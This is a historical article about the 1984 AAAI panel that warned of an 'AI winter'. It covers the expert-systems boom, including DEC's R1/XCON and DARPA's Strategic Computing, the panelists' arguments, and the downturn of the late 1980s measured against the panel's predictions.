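# The 1984 "Dark Ages of AI" panel and its warning of an AI winter

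## The expert systems boom and the state of AI in 1984

"The Dark Ages of AI" was a panel discussion at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, in August 1984. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University, wanted to know whether expectations of AI had risen so high that disappointment would wreck support for the field. The transcript, published in the association's magazine in Fall 1985, contains an early printed use of "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after expectations are disappointed. McDermott described a worst case, which he called unlikely, in which AI collapsed within five years. Part of this later happened, and people have since quoted the panel as a prophecy.

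The field showed no signs of a downturn in 1984. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes an AAAI meeting that was starting to feel like a trade show and a job market where people with a few months of AI experience could get lucrative work. Most of the excitement came from one kind of program, the expert system.

### How an expert system works

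An expert system performs a narrow task by applying hand-written if-then rules that capture what human specialists know. Early AI researchers had hoped to build general reasoning machines, but by the 1970s many of them had concluded that a program can't reason usefully without a great deal of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University took this idea furthest. Its program Dendral worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and its program Mycin diagnosed blood infections.

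The design keeps the rules separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that decides which rule to apply next. Feigenbaum's group could therefore remove the medical rules from Mycin and keep the engine as Emycin, a reusable "shell" for rules from other fields. A knowledge engineer wrote those rules. According to Haigh, the engineer interviewed an expert, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, traced the chain of rules behind each mistake and asked the expert what should change.

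A small case shows the engine at work. The rules here are a simplified invention in the style of R1, a program that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Suppose a customer orders a processor and a disk drive but forgets the controller, the circuit board that connects them. The program holds a list of current facts, its working memory: the task is checking the order, the order contains a processor and a disk drive, and the cabinet has four free slots. It also has three rules:

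- Rule A: if the task is checking the order, and the order contains a disk drive but no controller for it, then add a controller.
- Rule B: if the task is checking the order, then change the task to placing boards.
- Rule C: if the task is placing boards, and a controller has no slot yet, and the cabinet has room for it, then put the controller there and mark those slots as full.

On every cycle the engine compares all the rules with working memory, chooses one whose conditions hold, and "fires" it, meaning that it carries out the rule's action. On the first cycle both A and B match. R1's rule language, OPS, selects the more specific match. A uses every fact that B uses and one more, so A fires and adds a controller to the order. A then no longer matches, so B fires and changes the task. C fires next and gives the controller its slots. After that no rule matches and the program stops. The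 sequence A, B, C follows from the facts at each step, so nobody had to write it down. In principle, programmers can add a new rule without changing the old ones, which was a large part of the method's appeal.

Real rules were more detailed. John McDermott's *R1* (1980) gives an English translation of a rule with eight conditions, on matters such as the electrical load on a connector. The rule only moves the program on to checking whether a panel has space.

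### R1 at DEC

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, designed R1. He also sat on the 1984 panel and is easy to confuse with its chair, Drew McDermott. The program's name comes from a joke that he left unfinished in a footnote: "Four years ago I couldn't even say 'knowledge engineer', now I ..." The missing words are "are one", which is how "R1" sounds when read aloud.

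DEC let customers assemble their own machines from a long list of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, out of 420 that the company supported, and orders often lacked something essential. Staff checked each order by hand. DEC had tried several times to automate the work with ordinary programming and failed. McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), recalls that the manager in charge did not believe in the new approach enough to pay for it, so the university built a prototype first. The prototype had about 250 rules, took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders.

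The version of R1 that McDermott described in June 1980 had 772 rules. Of these, 480 dealt with configuration, and the rest held general knowledge that the program needed to use them. Histories often give R1 480 rules at its first release, which counts only the configuration rules.

In October and November 1979, DEC tested the program on 50 recent orders, and six experts who checked its output found 12 mistakes. McDermott corrected the rules responsible, and R1 then configured all the orders correctly, firing an average of 1,056 rules on each. DEC, which called the program XCON, used it regularly in its factories from January 1980.

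Regular use went less smoothly than the test. Between May and December 1980, by McDermott's account, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, though people had expected R1 to get at least 90% right. Some reports came from readers' confusion or bad input, but many exposed wrong or missing rules. The fifty orders in the test had been a tiny sample of what customers could ask for. The factories also disliked that R1 completed incomplete orders, about a fifth of the total, which McDermott had thought was the point of the program. They wanted to assemble what the customer had bought and telephone about the rest.

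A rewrite at Carnegie Mellon cut the rule base to about 500 rules by removing duplication and finding better generalisations, but by the end of 1980 it had grown back to about 850. Stephen Polit of DEC put it at 2,500 in *R1 And Beyond*, published in the winter of 1984–85. By then XCON configured every VAX-11 system that DEC made in the United States. Polit called this a success, but he wrote that DEC's engineers had needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program themselves. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

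During the boom, R1 was the favourite proof that AI could be profitable. McDermott acknowledged that its success owed something to luck, which makes it harder to generalise from. He and DEC had nearly begun with the PDP-11, an older line of computers with more than ten times as many components as the VAX and vaguer constraints. McDermott thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted R1. The VAX task was big enough to be interesting, but the methods of the day could handle it comfortably.

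XCON's savings are less certain than its rule counts. Haigh writes that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system together, and a University of Auckland course text also attributes a claim of about $40 million a year to DEC. Another version gives $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year. The most nearly contemporary figure is $25 million a year, from Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article from about 1987. Neither McDermott's 1980 paper nor Polit's account from inside the company gives a dollar amount. Savings of tens of millions of dollars a year are plausible for the later 1980s, and the claim probably came from DEC, but it is poor evidence of what anyone could have demonstrated in 1984.

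### Companies and governments

Investors funded expert systems companies before anyone had audited the systems' results. Start-ups sold expert system shells, consulting, and versions of the programming languages Prolog and Lisp, the main AI language of the time. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies, and John McDermott founded one, the Carnegie Group. Two firms that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold machines for running Lisp.

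Large companies set up their own AI groups. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists IBM, DEC, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors among those that built expert systems for internal use, and cites typical estimates of about $1 billion in investment for 1985. According to Time, IBM did not give an executive company-wide responsibility for AI until 1984. Membership in the professional association AAAI also grew, from 7,492 to 8,651 in the first three months of 1985 (AAAI, 1985).

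Governments were the other source of money, and much of their spending was a reaction to Japan. In 1982 the Japanese state began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason over stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. Britain responded with its Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. In the United States, Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as an economic threat. He warned that Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and he asked for a national plan on the scale of the space shuttle. He was one of the most vocal advocates of public funding, and he also had a private stake in expert systems through companies that stood to gain from such a plan, though this does not make him wrong about Japan.

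The Strategic Computing Initiative was the American programme that mattered most to the panel. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency and a main funder of American AI, began it in 1983 and promoted it to Congress by promising direct military uses. Haigh, drawing on a history of the programme by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, writes that DARPA assumed the existing methods for expert systems, language understanding and computer vision were ready for large-scale use and lacked only faster hardware. DARPA would pay for that hardware, including computers with many processors working in parallel, and then combine it with the existing methods in military systems.

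A self-driving vehicle was to be the test case. This was a risky choice because such a vehicle needs vision, planning and fast computing to work together in real time, and a weakness in any of them can stop it. Failure would also be hard to hide. Developers can obscure a language program's weaknesses by choosing good examples, but a general or a member of Congress can see whether a vehicle stays on the road.

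### What the field remembered of the 1970s

Older researchers had seen sponsors lose patience before. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill judged in a 1973 report that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and government support shrank to a few universities. In the United States, DARPA stopped funding its speech understanding programme in the mid-1970s. Senator follows the usual interpretation and describes these events as a first AI winter that ran from the mid-1970s to 1980.

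Haigh argues that the first winter "never happened" and that the 1970s were a decade of steady growth for AI research. In an earlier column, from December 2023, he cited the growth of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Teaching expanded as well. Seven AI textbooks came out between 1971 and 1977, and in 1978 the ACM recommended an AI elective for undergraduates.

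This is good evidence against a general collapse, though the membership figures need some care. Computer science as a whole was booming. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in it in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, so an AI group could triple in size just by growing with the wider field. The membership figures also don't show what happened to large grants. Haigh himself mentions a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute that lost its DARPA funding. Most likely, AI grew overall while funding cuts by single sponsors badly hurt particular laboratories and most of British AI. Someone who had lived through one of those cuts could reasonably fear another in 1984, regardless of the national totals.

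### Doubts already in print

Some of the unease came from people who had reason to be pleased. Polit ended his article on DEC's success, which began as a talk at the AAAI's 1983 conference, by warning other companies against inflated expectations.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the field's founders and the AAAI's president until 1984, worried about the research itself. In December 1983 he called for more basic research in his president's message in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 4, No. 4). His next message, *We Need Better Standards for AI Research* (McCarthy, 1984), appeared in an issue dated 15 September, a few weeks after the panel. It criticizes a "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a paper reports that a computer has done something new but nobody can tell what science has learned from it. Often the author had tried the program on only one sample problem, so readers could suspect that it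 would solve no others. McCarthy wanted authors to state how general their programs were and students to look for simple cases that broke them. He disagreed with some people's accusation that AI researchers were trying to fool the public and the funding agencies, and saw no reason to think his colleagues less motivated to do good work than other scientists.

Roger Schank of Yale, later one of the panelists, argued in *The Current State Of AI* (1983) that AI had lived for years on large DARPA grants that let professors do as they pleased, but that publicity and new capital now obliged the field to produce results. He warned that sponsors would sooner or later tell it to "put up or shut up". He doubted that expert systems were ready for the market. They did not learn from their mistakes, and he did not consider a program AI unless it learned. He also did not consider it research to apply the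 same technique to another trade, such as paint production.

Schank also described how a commercial failure would spread to the rest of the field. AI was prosperous because jobs and research money were plentiful, and both depended on outsiders believing in it. If business came to think AI a failure, he wrote, DARPA would not be able to withstand the outside pressure, and universities would stop wanting AI people. He concluded that the field's whole future depended on whether the AI companies succeeded. But he also worried that success would make AI "established and stodgie", because people would study it to get jobs. Either way, the purists of the 1960s and 1970s might lose their place in the field.

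## What the panelists said in Austin

The panel met on Friday 10 August 1984, in the last session of the conference. Its full title was "The 'Dark Ages' of AI: Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?" That morning DARPA staff had presented the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had $300 million to spend in its first three years. One of the questions the organisers had suggested for the DARPA staff was whether the plan was "wildly overambitious".

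The phrase "AI winter" was in writing before the panel met. In late June, Allen (1984) posted the conference programme to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, under the title *AAAI 84 schedule*. The organisers wrote in the programme that many AI researchers were starting to talk about a coming "AI winter". The organisers blamed the high expectations for AI partly on the researchers themselves, partly on sensational journalism and partly on a "will to believe" among key people in the military and industry. The better-known text is the panel transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), published thirteen months after the panel. In both texts, the phrase is attributed to people who were already using it, so neither is its origin.

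### The worst case

Drew McDermott opened with the "deep unease" he saw among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. They worried that expectations had risen too high and that this would end in disaster. He then asked the audience to imagine the following, five years on:

- The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll".
- The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government immediately gets out of computing.
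- Every start-up fails.
- Texas Instruments, the oil-services company Schlumberger and all the other companies lose interest.
- There is a backlash, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.
- Researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

McDermott said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter". The name alludes to nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the Earth. Scientists had publicised the hypothesis in late 1983, so the audience would have known it. McDermott added that someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant that nuclear weapons had lost their funding.

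He then said he didn't think the scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He had called the panel because people were nervous, and he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public so the winter would not come.

The list is deliberately extreme, since every sponsor gives up at about the same time. McDermott didn't explain how one failure would lead to the next, beyond using the word "backlash". An army vehicle driving off the road does not by itself give an oil company a reason to close its AI group. The panelists disagreed about whether failures were linked in this way.

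### Would disappointed sponsors walk away?

Roger Schank had already argued in print that commercial failure would spread to the universities, and in Austin he described how this would happen. Schlumberger, Xerox, Hewlett-Packard, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had all set up AI groups, but he said the field had too few trained people to staff them. Many members of these groups had read an AI book and had only peripheral experience of the subject. The groups would produce less than their companies expected, and the companies' presidents would then complain to people above DARPA, at the level of the Secretary of Defense. Schank thought this could happen even if the technology worked and the staff were good, because the work might take more years than anyone had expected.

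He dismissed the press and the public as irrelevant. When he had explained his research to people twenty years earlier, they were surprised that computers couldn't do it already, and he expected people would always think computers could already do such things. Start-ups founded by AI researchers worried him less than corporate groups did, because the founders had been forced to learn how to build a product. He told the audience that he had an interest here, since he had just started a company that made educational software.

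Schank also feared that the "dark ages" would come if people stopped doing the science, whatever happened to the budget. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Industry was offering people large sums to develop products, and running a university laboratory was as hard as ever. He thought the community's expectations were too low, because its members had forgotten that they were there to do science and were nowhere near a solution. He said he too had promised too much. His colleague Eugene Charniak had told him so ten years earlier, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he hadn't, and that fifty might not be enough.

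Some of his evidence was hearsay. He had heard that the conference accepted only completed work, which would shut out new and half-formed ideas, but said he didn't know whether this was true and hadn't attended many sessions. In the proceedings, AAAI (1984) attributed the "surprisingly small number of papers accepted" partly to its wish for uniformly excellent work. This confirms that reviewing was strict, but not that there was a rule against unfinished ideas.

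John McDermott, the designer of R1, attacked the premise of the whole panel. He agreed that AI had made little progress so far and that it needed research money. He did not see why people who had expected the wrong thing would stop paying when they found out. He went through four mistakes that a sponsor could make:

- Sponsors might overestimate what AI programs can do. McDermott had met people with science-fiction ideas about computers, but they became cautious when he asked how a program could help in their own work. He was often the one who proposed the grander role for it. If they received something useful but less wonderful than they had hoped for, they would still be better off than before.
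- They might underestimate the training needed to build a system. Researchers said that AI systems were "easier" to build than conventional programs, and some listeners heard "easy". But managers know from other kinds of work that nobody becomes competent in a day. A manager who sent five or ten people to a one-day tutorial would know that he was taking a risk, and would be unlikely to react violently when it failed.
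- They might expect every project to succeed. Even experienced people abandoned many of the systems they tried to build. As long as a reasonable fraction turned out to be truly helpful, the others would assume that they'd have better luck next time.
- They might expect a finished system never to make a mistake. Human experts make mistakes too, and users would come to understand why the technology had limits.

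In each case, he concluded, people would end up better informed about AI and would not feel cheated.

Schank and McDermott were probably generalising from different customers. McDermott knew people who had come to an expert with a particular problem, and talking to the expert had tempered their wild expectations. His own program, R1, supports his argument, since DEC kept and improved it despite early complaints from the factories. But DEC had Carnegie Mellon to help with the repairs. Schank was talking about companies without such help, whose presidents would see a bill and a poor result without learning much about the reasons. One audience member agreed with Schank, saying that much of the big money was going to companies that trained people from a book and a tutorial, and that these companies did have high expectations. Another had visited large companies with serious research programmes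 and good products and thought they would make up for the rest, but nobody said how many companies of either kind there were.

McDermott's argument about failed projects also depended on visible successes. The first questioner from the floor asked the panel to name expert systems, other than R1, that had been used successfully in the past five years. R1 was "fast becoming ancient history", and he couldn't see any others. McDermott named ACE, CATS-1 and the Drilling Advisor, but admitted he didn't know how regularly their owners used them or how much money they saved. He knew DEC's programs better. It had four or five besides R1, including one that many salespeople were beginning to use and a fairly simple one that was partly in use at a manufacturing plant. He thought that in a few more years the list would be much longer, and people would no longer have to search for enough names to avoid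 embarrassment. This was a weak answer to the question, because five years after R1's first tests, McDermott, its designer, could not name a second system with a comparable record.

Near the end, a man from a Fortune 50 company tried to reassure the panel. His firm had a four-person AI group that didn't claim to do AI research. The group would look for small improvements and not "try for a home run and strike out swinging". He expected steady demand for such work to flatten the boom-and-bust cycle. When asked how much AI his people knew, he answered, "Very little." Schank said he would be more comfortable if the company called them smart programmers working on hard problems. The man replied that the company was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI" to manage expectations. Schank wished he could check on the group in two years.

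In Drew McDermott's scenario, people rename their projects after they lose funding, but this company was doing it at the height of the boom, as a precaution. A name change is therefore poor evidence of an AI winter unless something else shows that support has fallen.

### The view from DARPA

Ron Ohlander was the only panelist who spoke for a funding agency, so his view of Schank's argument matters more than most. It is easy to miss because the magazine left him out of the byline. The journal's record of the transcript (McDermott and colleagues) still lists only the other five speakers as authors, though the programme named Ohlander in advance and his remarks fill about a page.

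Ohlander described four possible futures: development might continue unabated, there might be a shakeout and some realignment, disillusionment might push the field back to where it had been four or five years earlier, or the collapse Drew McDermott had described might happen. He expected the shakeout to come soon, among both the makers of AI machines and the expert systems companies. He expected government funding to continue through it and probably to grow.

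He based part of his case on existing commitments. DARPA was keeping its basic AI programme at about the same level and adding Strategic Computing, the Army was supporting a university laboratory, the Navy had set up a laboratory of its own, and the Air Force was organising a consortium of universities. He based the rest on his three or so years at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, where he had looked at practically every project that involved computers. All of them had trouble, and many failed, ran over budget or arrived late, but the government kept buying such systems because there were enough "key successes" among them. He predicted that the same would happen with AI.

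This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that failures alone must end a programme, but it is less convincing as a forecast for research. The Navy needs working electronics, so when one contractor fails it has to pay another, whereas nobody has to replace a research grant. A government could keep buying software with some AI in it and still cut funding for the laboratories, which Schank and John McDermott wanted to protect.

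A questioner asked what DARPA had learned from its retreat from speech research in the 1970s, now that Strategic Computing was funding speech again with high hopes. Ohlander took this as a question about politics rather than technology. He hadn't been there at the time, but from what others had told him, the agency had dropped the programme in favour of newer things that people wanted to do, while most of its AI work stayed intact. He put the chances of a repeat at "nil", because awareness of AI was much greater and the head of DARPA supported it enthusiastically.

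His explanation gives reason to doubt his confidence. If DARPA dropped speech research because its managers preferred something newer, good results would not necessarily protect the next programme. Nor would a director's enthusiasm, since the director would one day leave.

A mathematician in the audience was less sure that individuals would be safe. In the early 1960s, he said, universities could not produce enough mathematics PhDs, but by the late 1960s many of the people who had trained could not find work in the subject. He expected AI to survive as a field, but not all of the people in the room or their students to survive in it. They could call themselves computer scientists, he said, and if that failed, they could call themselves mathematicians in five to ten years, when "We'll need you again." This kind of glut can happen without the disappointed sponsors the panel was warning about,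 because young people who see a shortage train for it and then enter the job market together several years later.

### Chandrasekaran's "AI dusk"

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected something milder than a winter. He said there might be an "AI dusk", which could be better than the hard sunshine of Austin. He expected the bubble to become smaller and less fragile rather than burst.

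He was sure that AI had already proved its worth, through the idea that thinking is a kind of computation and through new ways of building software. He thought the recent excitement also had a real basis, because researchers had learned how much intelligent behaviour depends on knowledge. But their theories of knowledge were weak, and their theories of how to use it were weaker still. Nobody had worked out what the existing methods could and could not do, and people believed instead in the "omnipotence of simple architectures". They saw a few working systems and assumed that the rest would follow from faster machines and larger systems, with perhaps 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames (data structures that each describe a typical object or situation).

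Chandrasekaran thought the hard part was what he called epistemic analysis, which meant working out what knowledge a task requires and how people use it before writing any rules. It was difficult to teach, and with the same tools some people built extremely interesting systems while others could not. He expected AI to be blamed for the others' failures. He also expected it to suffer from what he called dilution. People had reduced AI to expert systems, expert systems to rules, and rules to Lisp, until anyone who wrote a Lisp program believed he was doing AI.

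His remedy was to publish a list of what the field knew how to do and let others apply it. He said many useful products would be "10% AI and 90% other", and that AI might be better off if they became a separate business. He compared the field's prospects with those of biotechnology, whose claims people had thought incredible five years earlier. The biotechnology companies had not gone bust, and many had returned to solid research. He rejected the comparison with machine translation, an earlier disappointment, because he thought that work had rested on too few ideas.

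Schank blamed poor results on badly trained staff. Chandrasekaran's argument adds a technical cause. If he was right, even well-trained staff with faster machines would run into trouble, because they would be scaling up methods whose limits nobody understood. Ohlander had not addressed this problem. Strategic Computing relied heavily on faster hardware, so a shortage of good theory could have hurt it even with full funding.

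The published wording of Chandrasekaran's talk is not fully reliable. He later complained that the magazine had garbled his remarks, sometimes adding or omitting a "not". One likely error is the statement that the problem "isn't underestimation" of how many kinds of knowledge structure there are, since the surrounding argument makes sense only if he said that it was. He also appears to say that he believes faster architecture "could do the trick", in a passage criticising that belief. His general argument is still clear because he returns to it several times.

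The rest of the transcript has smaller faults. The two DEC programs that John McDermott mentioned appear as "XCEL" and "IMAX", which look like a typist's guesses at XSEL and IMACS. The speaker who challenged the Fortune 50 man about his staff's training is labelled "Audience", but this was almost certainly Schank, who continues the same point under his own name a few lines later. Drew McDermott's opening is clear and consistent with the programme the organisers wrote before the meeting, so the scenario and his disclaimer are more reliable.

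### What the public feared

Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, who represented the press, had come from a seminar that Isaac Asimov ran in New York State, where members of the public spent several days discussing AI. Marvin Minsky of MIT attended the seminar as an adviser. (Minsky was not on the Austin panel, though later accounts often attribute the warning to him.) The seminar participants hardly distinguished AI from computers in general. They cared most about education and then about what AI might reveal about how people think, which Waldrop took to be roughly the reverse of researchers' priorities.

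Waldrop was struck most by the exaggerated fears that accompanied the exaggerated hopes. People worried that computers would be used to watch them, take their jobs, and make them cogs in a vast machine. He thought these fears had some basis, because expert systems would put people out of work, at least for a time, and a language program might one day monitor telephone calls. He said AI researchers should take a position on the effects of their work, just as physicists were expected to worry about arms control and chemists about toxic waste. He thought that if researchers had something substantial to say about these matters, reporters would have less need to strain for sensational headlines. He did not argue that public fear would cut research budgets.

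Waldrop sided with John McDermott on inflated hopes. The people at the seminar believed that AI could do anything in general, but they expected so little of any particular use that he had to keep raising their expectations of what a teaching machine might do. He did not expect the sensational coverage to have a tremendous effect on serious decision-makers.

Some of the press was already sceptical. Laws (1984), who edited AIList, an e-mail digest for AI researchers, noted just before the conference that *Business Week* had put AI on its cover and that about 40 companies were trying to sell expert systems. The same digest carried a newspaper column by John Dvorak that mocked one of these companies, Teknowledge, for charging $12,000 for software that ran on a $2,000 personal computer. Its demonstration program was a wine adviser with 100 entries in its knowledge base, and Dvorak concluded that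 the product was too limited to build even an expert system this mundane. Laws replied that the company had probably meant only to show what kind of program a customer could make. Dvorak was challenging the claims of a company founded by Stanford professors, which is not the role the conference organisers had described for the press.

### Reactions after the conference

The disagreement over science and business continued after the meeting. A student had asked Schank how to bring back debate and reduce selling. Schank answered that business would only take up more of the conference, and that the AAAI should also run one without booths or tutorials and "see how many people show up". John McCarthy said from the floor that the association already sponsored workshops and invited people to propose more.

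In the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* (1985), John Gavin of Poughkeepsie, New York, reported that more than 3,000 people had attended and that the organisers had turned away another 1,000. He thought research papers did not draw such crowds, and suggested moving the tutorials, the exhibition and the technology transfer sessions to another week. He counted himself among the new members who valued them.

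Marty Kalin of DePaul University opposed a split. He sent in a letter parodying the dispute, set at a meeting of the "Copernicus Association" in Florence in August 1632, where theoretical "gazers" quarrel with practical "grubbers" over the telescope. One gazer predicts that military and commercial people will be "sorely disappointed in the end" and will withdraw their funds from everyone, sending the field back into "the dark ages". The letter does not mention the panel, but the phrase and the argument are close enough to suggest that Kalin had heard it. A grubber answers that merchants and princes pay for the better lenses that the gazers need for their speculations.

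## The downturn of 1987 to the early 1990s, compared with what the panel said

Drew McDermott set his worst case five years ahead, in August 1989. By then the market for Lisp machines had collapsed, the best-known expert systems companies were struggling, and DARPA had cancelled its self-driving vehicle. These setbacks came close together but had largely separate causes. For example, a law on the federal deficit led to the first big cut at DARPA.

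### Lisp machines

Customers bought Lisp machines because ordinary computers ran Lisp slowly. By around 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo could run Lisp well at a far lower price, and software firms sold versions of the language for them. The makers of Lisp machines couldn't keep up. Senator points out that the workstation companies also had many more customers, which presumably let them spread the cost of each new design over more machines.

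A laboratory that switched to a Sun workstation could keep its AI programs, so falling sales of Lisp machines are poor evidence that buyers had lost faith in AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes the Lisp machine market as "clearly tied" to the Strategic Computing Initiative, but the initiative had about as much to spend in 1987 as in 1986, so a loss of government money doesn't explain the timing of the fall in sales. Most Lisp machine companies had failed by the early 1990s, but this took longer than in popular accounts, which describe a half-billion-dollar industry vanishing in a single year.

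### Expert systems and their upkeep

Cheaper hardware did not solve the problems of expert systems. One was brittleness, meaning that a program gives bad answers when a case falls outside its rules. Rule A in the simplified R1 example, for instance, adds a missing disk controller. If DEC began selling a drive with a built-in controller, the program would keep adding a useless part until somebody rewrote the rule. The program could not learn from its mistakes, so every change in the product line meant more work for its maintainers.

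By 1989, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining all its internal expert systems, not just XCON. If each person cost the company $100,000 a year, a figure assumed here only for scale, upkeep came to about $6 million a year. That is far less than the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save, but it would use up most of the savings in the lowest estimate.

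Few other companies could afford such a staff, especially when a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas in laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, but expert systems sold badly because a company that wanted to automate its experts' work had to hire new experts to maintain the program.

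The software firms had also misjudged what customers would pay for. They sold shells that contained no knowledge, but most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting that knowledge. Senator says buyers wanted finished systems for their own line of business. Even a good system might save little, because it often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis.

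Teknowledge, the company with the wine adviser, had several of these problems at once. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how DARPA paid it to build ABE, a general tool for making expert systems. ABE arrived late and lacked some of the promised features. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, wanted software written in C, a widely used conventional language, but the second DARPA contract did not let Teknowledge spend money on translating ABE from Lisp. The company went back to consulting and custom programming, and merged with another firm in 1989.

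Not all expert systems disappeared. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use, in a North American market worth about $250 million. Some companies with strong knowledge-engineering groups still reported substantial savings.

### DARPA

DARPA's computing offices lost funding before the Lisp machine market fell. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget. The act and an earlier cut by Congress reduced the combined budget of the offices that ran Strategic Computing from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July. Carnegie Mellon got one experimental vehicle instead of the five it had expected.

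AI also lost its protector inside the agency when Robert Cooper, the director whose support Ron Ohlander had cited in Austin, left in July 1985. Ohlander left that summer too. James Tegnalia, the acting director, cared more about weapons than computers and held back some of the programme's money, so it was already short of funds when its best-known project came up for review.

That project, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was doing fairly well. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country near Denver, past gullies and bushes, on a route its software had planned from a digital map. At a formal demonstration that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, 4 kilometres an hour above the target, and steered around plastic trash cans.

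The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers at Martin Marietta, the contractor, but called the work "too much demo-driven". The plan had been to build in new research, but to meet each demonstration deadline the company spent much of its effort combining existing techniques. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers used it. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

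Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He thought AI was possible in principle, but that its methods worked only on small problems and more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. On his first trip to the West Coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each project head stood alone at the other. Each had fifteen minutes or less to justify the project's funding. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him three years of measured progress, and he told them he saw no new ideas. Edward Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz treated him fairly.

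Between 1987 and 1989 the AI and robotics budget of Schwartz's office fell from $47 million to less than $31 million. Schwartz sharply cut funding for expert systems but increased it for speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon's robot vehicle, and he started new work on neural networks. His superior, Craig Fields, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

Strategic Computing never formally ended. Its goals kept changing, and *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights the finding in Roland and Shiman's book that DARPA tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme on the programme. Fields did not mention it by name when he testified to Congress about the budget in March 1990. Its work on parallel computers moved into a new initiative for high-performance computing, and in 1993 the programme disappeared from DARPA's budget.

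### How much money AI lost

The National Research Council reports federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars, for the years around the panel. The total includes applied work and Strategic Computing.

| Year | Total federal AI research | DARPA, basic research only | Civilian agencies, basic research only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
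| 1986 | 252.0 | 41.0 | 23.5 |
| 1987 | 257.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| 1988 | 274.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

Total AI research funding more than doubled in the four years after the panel. In 1988 DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell by $8 million, but civilian agencies increased theirs by $8.5 million, so the total for basic research hardly changed. A laboratory that depended on DARPA grants could therefore have a very bad year even though national funding did not fall.

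These totals seem to count nearly all of Strategic Computing as AI, including its parallel computers and microchips. The programme accounts for $116 million of the 1986 total, which is its entire allocation for that year in Roland and Shiman's history. The totals would therefore not show a shift of money from AI to hardware within the programme. They also stop in 1988, just as Schwartz's cuts began. For later years, the National Research Council reports only that DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

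Interest in the field fell for longer than these budget figures show. In *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most. But he found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

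### The worst case, item by item

| The worst case for 1989 | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | The vehicle passed its test in November 1987, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988. The programme had its largest budget in 1988 and was gone by 1993. | Close on the outcome, wrong on the cause |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan immediately gets out of computing | The project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Japan's trade ministry began another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, the same year. | Half right, and late |
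| Every start-up fails | Most Lisp machine companies had failed by the early 1990s. Carnegie Group lasted until a takeover in 1998 and Inference until one in 1999. Teknowledge operated until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. | Too strong |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments stopped making Lisp machines. DEC still had its 59 maintainers in 1989. AI-related patents in the United States, most of them held by companies, rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. | Wrong about "all" |
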